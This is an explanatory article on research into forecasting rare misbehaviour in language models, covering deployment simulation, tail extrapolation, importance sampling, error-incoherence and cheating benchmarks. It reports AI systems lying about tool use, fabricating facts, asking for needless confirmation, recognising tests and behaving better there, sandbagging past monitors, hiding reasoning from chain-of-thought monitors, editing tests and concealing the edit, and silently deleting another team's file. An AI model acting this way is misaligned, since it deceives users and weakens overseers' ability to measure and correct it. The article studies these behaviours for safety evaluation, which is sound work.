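If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its uses, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence sets this chance to 5%, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05). Since ln(0.05) is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Even a rate just below that could mean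 about a million failures in a billion uses, and people query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*).

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero. But no practical number of tests without misbehaviour will lower the bound to the rates that matter for very dangerous behaviour. This makes it difficult to write a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release).

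### Replaying old conversations

If a failure is common enough to count, testers can estimate its rate by drawing their tests from real use. OpenAI did this on a large scale in a study it released in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replay old conversations with the new model in place of the old one. Their method has five steps:

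1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the grader (another language model, which labels each reply), and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
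5. After release, apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and software removed identifying details first. The sample left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forms of harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to have finished a task.

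The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective, so the best evidence comes from GPT-5.4. The team registered forecasts for it on 6 March 2026, before its release. They made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Nobody could have tuned either set to fit the results, but the second set came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release the model.

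### Is it better than assuming no change?

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two other forecasts. One came from Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already uses for testing before releases. The other was the crude forecast that every rate would stay the same.

In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. This comparison is a little unfair to Challenging Prompts, because three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where it found no failures in any model and so gave no direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven out of ten.

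Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour category and model release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The correlation overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others in every model. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the actual rates have a correlation of about 0.88 with the simulated rates and about 0.87 with the old rates from GPT-5.2.

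The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 (the no-change forecast) | Simulated rate for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
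| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts were very accurate. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and the forecast was only 4% too low. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was a sharp fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

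To compare the methods overall, the researchers had registered a scoring rule in advance. If a method forecasts a rate p, and graders then find K cases in N replies, its score is

−[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better, and a method scores badly if it gave a low probability to what happened. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse than the no-change forecast's. The study therefore does not support the hypothesis that simulation is more accurate than assuming no change (p = 0.66). A few common categories dominate the average. The simulation would have had the better average if the category for fabricated facts were left out, and would have been much further behind if the one for lying about tools were left out.

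Williams and colleagues stress that the simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with three of the other nine. But nobody knows in advance which categories will change, and a no-change forecast is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed. Still, a developer who mainly wants warning of a sudden jump might reasonably accept some extra error in the categories that change little.

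The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour found none in about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. The rule of three would give a much lower upper limit, about 0.0004%. Theirs is higher because they assume the audit reliably detects a behaviour only if it appears at least ten times, and they allow for up to ten unknown kinds. They have only one known example to test the audit on, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. When they later ran the audit on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, it found the behaviour.

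### Why the forecasts went wrong

A replay's estimate can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the model's real working conditions. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This test uses the same model and conversations as real use, so any remaining error must come from the conditions. They then measured the effect of using old conversations by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the GPT-5.2 conversations.

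Unrealistic test conditions caused most of the largest errors. Under perfectly realistic conditions, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated the replayed answers differently from the live system, and they have since fixed this. That is encouraging, since engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can foresee what users will ask. But changes in what users ask could still cause errors. The models studied were fairly similar and people could use them in much the same way, whereas a model that can do something quite new may attract quite different requests.

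Rates also changed while a single model was in use. For the typical category, they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Forecasts based on more recent conversations would probably be better, but an estimate that was exactly right one week could still be wrong the next.

Agents are harder to replay because they use live websites and other outside systems, and letting an unreleased agent act on these could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to a coding agent. At first, when another model had to pick out the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the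 simulator the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations people had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Newer models wrote the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, and the paper compared their rates of misbehaviour with OpenAI's private figures.

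In the main study, forecasts from WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 for the three newest models, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Tests using WildChat conversations did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, even though no model in the original conversations had done it, so old conversations can reveal new faults in newer models.

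The method was much less accurate for behaviour involving tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished the work, and the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Outside auditors can use such data to study chatbots, but can't learn much from it about coding agents.

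### From a failed attempt to a probability

OpenAI says its simulations can't measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to estimate such risks without waiting for a failure.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows a specified behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request once, a tester can't tell from that refusal whether the chance of it complying was one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Testers can estimate this chance by asking the same question many times. For one exact answer, they can calculate the chance directly from the probabilities that the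 model gives to each token.

A single answer can understate the risk that a model will respond harmfully to a request. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to several small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Small chances also add up over many queries. If 10,000 people each send a request that has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets one.

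Jones and colleagues want to know how large the highest elicitation probability will be among many more queries than they can test. They first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A higher p gives a higher ψ. The double logarithm spreads the probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, over a scale with no upper or lower limit. The next step relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random quantities. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that it will be the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance that the maximum is no more than x is

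exp(−e^(−(x − μ)/β))

where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, e^(−(x − μ)/β) is tiny, and since exp(−ε) ≈ 1 − ε for a tiny ε, the chance of exceeding x is about e^(−(x − μ)/β). The logarithm of this is −x/β + μ/β, which is a straight line in x. The same kind of line describes the top end of the individual scores. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries with a score above ψ, then for high scores

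ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

with a negative slope a. To forecast the score that one query in n will exceed, we set S to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set, extend it to the number of queries they expect after release, and convert the resulting score back to a probability with p = exp(−e^(−Q)).

The method is easier to follow using −log₁₀ p, where p is the elicitation probability. This number is 6 for a chance of one in a million. If the line is straight, it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−8, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10^−6. The number has fallen from 8 to 6, a factor of three-quarters, so it should fall to 4.5 for one query in 10,000 and to about 3.4 for one in 100,000. A tester whose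 worst query in 1,000 had a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour would therefore forecast a chance of about one in 2,400 for the worst query in 100,000.

### How accurate is the line?

Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to make each forecast, then checked it against 10,000 to 90,000 others.

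The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, this rose to 86%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, so the absolute errors averaged less than 0.02. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fitted to only the highest scores, and for safety an underestimate is worse than an overestimate.

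Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little computation but isn't quite what people want to know. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a key piece of information. Their forecasts of the highest probability had an average absolute error of 0.17, and were right in 75% of cases about whether it would exceed one half. In another experiment, they gave a model various system prompts (standing instructions from whoever sets up the model) and asked multiple-choice questions about gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was only 0.05, though answers to multiple-choice questions may be weak evidence of what an agent does.

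The assumption that the maximum follows a Gumbel distribution is a guess, supported by an analogy to the way a model's errors fall as developers train it for longer. Under the theorem, the maximum will usually follow one of three types of distribution, but testers have only a small part of the tail to judge which one applies. Ten points are also very few for fitting a line. The experiments covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the tests, whereas a real release might involve a million times as many.

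### When the line is too low

In all these experiments, the test queries and the later ones came from the same source. Each set of 100,000 requests came from one model following one set of instructions, so the requests were probably more alike than those of real users.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real prompts from WildChat that its compilers had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which were open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with up to 32 billion weights. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, they fitted the line to 250 prompts and checked it against 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

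They trace such errors to three main causes. If we take the forecast of the highest score and subtract the highest score that actually occurs, the difference is approximately

T + C − G

- T is sampling noise, which would remain even if the tail were perfectly straight. With ten points it tends to make the forecast too high. In 1,000 tests, the method treats the highest score as a one in 1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale it is on average nearer to one in 1,800, and this makes the extended line climb too fast.
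- C comes from curvature in the tail. If scores grow faster than the line as queries become rarer, the forecast is too low, and if they grow more slowly it is too high.
- G comes from a rare, risky kind of query that is missing from the test set but turns up later. It can only make the forecast too low.

G is the most worrying of these because it doesn't show up in the test results. In one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts will contain no attacks about 87% of the time, while a later set of 891 will contain at least one about 94% of the time. If the test set contains none, its ten highest scores may closely fit a line that describes only the ordinary prompts. If the later prompts also come from a different source, there is a further error, which Schwarzer and Niekum prove can be arbitrarily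 large even when the two sources are very similar by standard measures.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small part that stands in for the tests and a large part that stands in for real use. They fit the line to the small part, measure how far the highest scores in the large part are from it, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error.

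A model could become more predictable in this way by becoming more dangerous, since the error also shrinks if the risk of ordinary prompts rises towards the forecast. This happened in an early version, where the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main remedy is to allow an adjustment only where it would lower a prompt's risk. Another is to penalise changes in the model's ordinary answers.

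They tried this training on a model instructed never to reveal a password. It reduced the squared error of the forecast on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk of a leak on the same prompts, reduced the error by a factor of less than six. Both kinds of training also reduced the highest chance of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters afterwards.

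The gentler version of the method, which tries to change the model as little as possible, is a more useful test. On toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The improvement is real but modest. The training needs scores for many prompts, and the forecast was meant to avoid collecting them. The paper suggests that the method will be worthwhile when a developer needs many forecasts from small sets of tests.

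A model could also learn to do well on the score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply when the score covers only the first token. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a model with four billion weights. It leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies before training and in none afterwards. They haven't tried the method on models with more than eight billion weights.

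### Making rare failures common

Extrapolating from near misses is risky because no actual failures appear in the test data. Importance sampling makes failures appear more often in testing, then adjusts the estimate to correct for the increase. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate the probability that a single query will elicit a failure.

They first make an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they record its internal numbers on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add some multiple of this difference while the model is writing. The altered model gives harmful answers much more often. They sample k answers from it and estimate the original model's risk as

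(1/k) × the sum, over all harmful answers, of P(answer | original) / P(answer | unsafe)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. The tester samples from the unsafe version and counts each appearance of the answer as one ten-thousandth of a failure. On average this gives the correct rate, 0.1 × 0.0001 = one in 100,000, but the tester sees the answer after about ten samples instead of 100,000.

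If the unsafe version differs too much from the original, a few answers with very large weights will dominate the sum. The researchers therefore blend the two models, or switch back to the original partway through an answer, and search for the mixture whose estimates vary least. The method's estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

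They also found that harmless-looking changes of wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. They had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to trick the model being tested. They estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For one paraphrase of that request, the chance was 19%. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore nearly useless for predicting how a model will treat the subject.

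Testing many wordings of each request can improve the forecast. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their paraphrases to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But they split the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request in the second group must also have appeared in the first, worded differently. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the method would work for requests on new subjects.

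Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately producing many severe failures may be dangerous in itself. Testers can delete a harmful paragraph, but deleting the record of a test won't undo damage an agent did with real tools.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe a method that needs only a model's answers. It reaches a rare event in stages. The first might find the most extreme tenth of answers, and the next would explore similar prompts to find the most extreme tenth of the answers to those. Three such stages reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. With as few as 200 queries, they could estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers.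 However, their prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and the estimates change a lot with the way they generate them. They say these figures are for comparing models and don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

### What the numbers depend on

A statistical guarantee holds only if the test situations represent real use, the grader recognises the behaviour, and the model acts the same whether or not it is being tested. More samples can't make up for a failure in any of these conditions.

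Recent conversations are the best source of representative situations as long as people keep using models in the same way. Attackers, however, change their requests until something works. And if a new model can act in settings where nobody has observed it, records from the old settings may not be enough to predict its choices there. Bellot and colleagues proved that this can be true even for a competent agent with a known goal.

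For rare behaviour, the grader has to be extremely accurate. Suppose a model lies in ten of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every lie but also flags one honest reply in 1,000. It will flag about 110 replies, of which 100 are honest. Williams and colleagues used the same grader before and after release, so a forecast of 110 would look excellent despite these errors. Their comparison tests how well they can predict what the grader will flag, and any kind of deception that the grader always misses would be absent from both the forecast and the count after release. To recognise deception, their graders often rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which works only as long as that reasoning reveals the deception.

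Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines sampling more directly. In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test and misbehaves at some rate p otherwise. If it recognises a fraction a of n tests, only the other (1 − a) × n provide evidence about p, and the ceiling from the rule of three becomes 3/((1 − a) × n). If a model behaves well in all 3,000 tests but recognises 99% of them, the ceiling is 10% instead of 0.1%.

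A model can plausibly recognise 99% of tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own conversations and asked it to identify which were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. When nobody asked, it reasoned explicitly about being tested in only 27% of tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. So simulating conversations by replaying real ones removes most of the clues, at least for this model and for ordinary chat. Tests of agents that depend on simulated tools may contain other clues.

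The same questions arose in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks produced roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as it did for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra is also less likely to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, and it could deliberately underperform without detection when testers told it to. The lower rate of flags could therefore mean that the model misbehaves less, or that the monitors miss more of its misbehaviour. Apollo Research, which tested the model independently, noticed higher rates of evaluation awareness. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", according to the news site Transformer.

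OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's public tool use, so it can compare the rates of misbehaviour in simulation and in real use. However, if the monitors miss the same kinds of misbehaviour in both, the two rates will agree even though both are too low.

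## Are a model's failures consistent or scattered?

A forecast rate of misbehaviour doesn't show how the failures are distributed. Suppose a coding agent fails at three tasks in ten. If it fails at the same three every time, one round of tests is enough to predict each later failure, and a company using it can give those tasks to someone else. If it fails at a different three each time, more testing will give a more precise estimate of the failure rate but won't predict which tasks it will fail next.

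Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that much of the fear of advanced AI assumes it will fail consistently, by single-mindedly pursuing a wrong goal. Humans are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, yet their behaviour is often a "hot mess", inconsistent and self-defeating, and very capable AI might be the same. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether language models' failures are more often consistent or inconsistent.

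### Ten answers to one question

They divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely the answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

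Suppose someone asks a model the same four-option multiple-choice question ten times, and the right answer is A. To use the Brier score, we write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0). If the model answers A four times and B six times, its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0). The squared distance from this average to the right answer is bias², which is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72. The squared distance from the average is also 0.72 for each A, and 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 for each B, so the variance is (4 × 0.72 + 6 × 0.32) / 10 = 0.48. The total error is 0.72 + 0.48 = 1.2, and error-incoherence is the variance's share of that, 0.48 / 1.2 = 0.4.

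| Ten answers (A is right) | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 A, 6 B | 0.72 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 A, 2 B, 2 C, 2 D | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The two middle rows have the same number of right answers, but asking many more times and taking the most common answer would help in only one of them. It would give the right answer, A, where the errors are spread over three options, but B where all the errors fall on that option. Error-incoherence describes only the make-up of the error, not its size, so the most accurate model can have the highest value, as in the bottom row.

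For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. Their main results use a logarithmic measure of distance instead of a squared one, but they found similar results with the Brier score.

### Longer reasoning, more scatter

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and open models from the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench), and questions about safety, such as how the model regards being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general knowledge questions, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. For the software repairs, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed, so two different but equally correct repairs counted as the same result.

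Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning, or with the number of actions an agent took. Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning was substantially more incoherent, although about equally accurate. This correlation is useful to a forecaster even though it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes incoherence. A model that has become confused may reason for longer, and some wrong answers may only seem plausible after a long argument.

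Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because the models used the extra time to correct themselves. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't average its actions on live systems, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone, but a company could compare several runs on copies of its files.

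The results for model size are less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy general knowledge questions. Their errors on the hardest questions were more scattered, though the paper calls this trend "noisy". When the researchers grouped science questions by reasoning length instead, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

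### Learning to walk downhill

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that looks for the lowest point of a function. The function was bowl-shaped but curved 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another, which makes the lowest point harder to find. A hand-written program generated many downhill paths for training, each made of fixed-length steps. The networks learned to predict the next step from the current position. Both were written as digits, which the networks predicted the way a language model predicts text. The researchers then let each network follow its own predictions from several starting points.

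Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell much faster, so variance made up a growing share of the remaining error. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

That is weak evidence about misaligned goals. Every path in the training data led towards the correct minimum, so the experiment gave the networks little chance to learn a wrong goal and pursue it competently. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, adds that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability. They got stuck on the way to the minimum rather than heading for a different point.

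### Does scatter show that there is no aim?

The post's main criticism is that "incoherence" implies much more than the researchers measured. A model with very small variance and even smaller bias would count as almost completely incoherent, but that wouldn't show it was incapable of pursuing a harmful goal. One of the researchers replied that the word had caused confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team's revised summary uses "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

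A model can be inconsistent between runs but consistent within one. Suppose a coding agent cheats in one run out of ten, and in that run edits the tests, hides the edit and writes a false report. Across the ten runs, nine-tenths of the error is variance, as in the bottom row of the table. Within the bad run, however, the agent pursued an aim quite competently. The researcher who replied acknowledged that they hadn't studied whether errors within a single transcript are related. In another reply, the team argues that scattered failures are still preferable, because a wrong goal that varies between runs is less likely to persist over time. This makes plans that require cooperation between many runs less worrying, but it doesn't address the harm that a single run can do.

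Variation can also be part of a good strategy, as a commenter pointed out. A poker player who bluffs at random, for example, still has a stable aim. This objection matters little for exam questions, where varying the answer never helps, but it would matter in negotiations or security.

Another commenter thought the finding about harder tasks was trivial, because models naturally make more mistakes on them. But more mistakes don't automatically mean a larger share of scatter, because mistakes can also be consistent. A model that guesses evenly among four options has an error-incoherence of 0.5 on the Brier measure, compared with 0.9 for one that errs one time in ten.

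The post also accuses the paper of selective emphasis, because error-incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. For the Gemma 3 models, it fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. The team replied that two of its three settings showed a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. Those two were the downhill task and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and AI models from their impressions. Only the third setting, where the result was mixed, tested language models, so the post is right about size. The post accepts that the paper could have honestly reported a link between error-incoherence and task length.

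### Do exam questions bear on misalignment?

A deceptive model might behave well in tests and pursue its own goal elsewhere. The team replied that this would count as bias, since such a model consistently produces an unwanted outcome. That is true once the outcome occurs, but in the tests the model might make only ordinary scattered mistakes, and the figure measured there would not reveal its goal.

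Hägele and colleagues describe another limit. A model's bias includes both its average departure from the objective it was trained on and the difference between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe this difference was negligible in their tasks but expect it to dominate when developers reward the wrong thing and models become very capable. A model that learned to pass tests by any means could cheat very consistently. Their results therefore make them relatively more worried about cheating and less worried about goals that nobody trained for.

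The experiments used models from the summer of 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated them on models from late 2026. Newer agents do much longer tasks, so their failures would be more scattered if scatter still increases with task length. Companies are also training them to work reliably for longer. The team argues that this training reduces errors in general without favouring either kind, but nobody can tell from the 2025 figures whether this is true.

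### Cheating rates that differ by model

There is recent evidence that some models consistently cheat more often than others. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they span 11 environments and that testers ran each version five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

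The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap too wide to plausibly be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the gap between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1%, because it would take many thousands of runs per model to establish such a small difference. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates, but the developer isn't always a good guide to a model's rate. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

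An average like this doesn't show whether the cheating is scattered. A model that cheats in 60% of runs might cheat every time in 15 scenarios and never in the other 10, or it might cheat three times out of five in every scenario. Someone could predict what it will do in a given scenario only in the first case. The five repeats let testers check which pattern holds, so they should publish results for each scenario as well as the average.

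Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. This view may be right, but it assumes that the tendency carries over from one kind of task to another. GPT-5 cheated at very different rates on two sets of programming tasks with similar stakes, so the tendency does not always carry over.

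### Asking the model

If a model has stable tendencies, the easiest way to discover them would be to ask it. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether this works, using 12 models and nine sets of tests that covered behaviour such as cheating, lying under pressure and giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer. Each model predicted how often it would misbehave under various conditions, and the paper correlated these predictions with the measured rates.

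| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

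The models' answers seem to reflect a rough theory of how AI systems behave, but little knowledge specific to the model answering. Questions about "you" produced more flattering answers than questions about AI in general. Llama-3.3-70B, for instance, predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections on any subject. Larger models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

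Models' descriptions of their own personality are also a poor guide to their behaviour. Han and colleagues (2025) report in *The Personality Illusion* that instructing a model to adopt a persona changed how it described itself but had little or inconsistent effect on its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with ratings by people. In a subset of nine models, the two were unrelated or opposed on every trait except wordiness.

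A preference can also be very consistent without affecting the quality of a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. A ranking fitted to some of the choices predicted about 94% of the rest. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts, and told them a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the preferred text 76.8% of the time, so they were able to do better work. They did, however, do worse work for causes that are harmful by ordinary standards.

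Preferences do predict some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier AI Security Institute study, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026). It found that models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. So a stated preference may predict a model's recommendations fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how hard the model will work.

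Researchers can study models' preferences without relying on self-reports by making the models carry out the tasks they choose. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) did this with 20 models from ten providers and found that the models had similar preferences. Those preferences may be real, but they can't help much in predicting how one model will differ from another.

### Model, task or chance?

To separate these influences, testers need to run several models on the same tasks, several times each. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the pattern in a model's behaviour is its own with

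model-specific share = 1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of other models, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.9 and c is 0.95, for example, the share is about 0.10. That was roughly the figure for cheating. For getting questions right it was 0.04, and for whether agents kept to a policy it was as high as 0.97.

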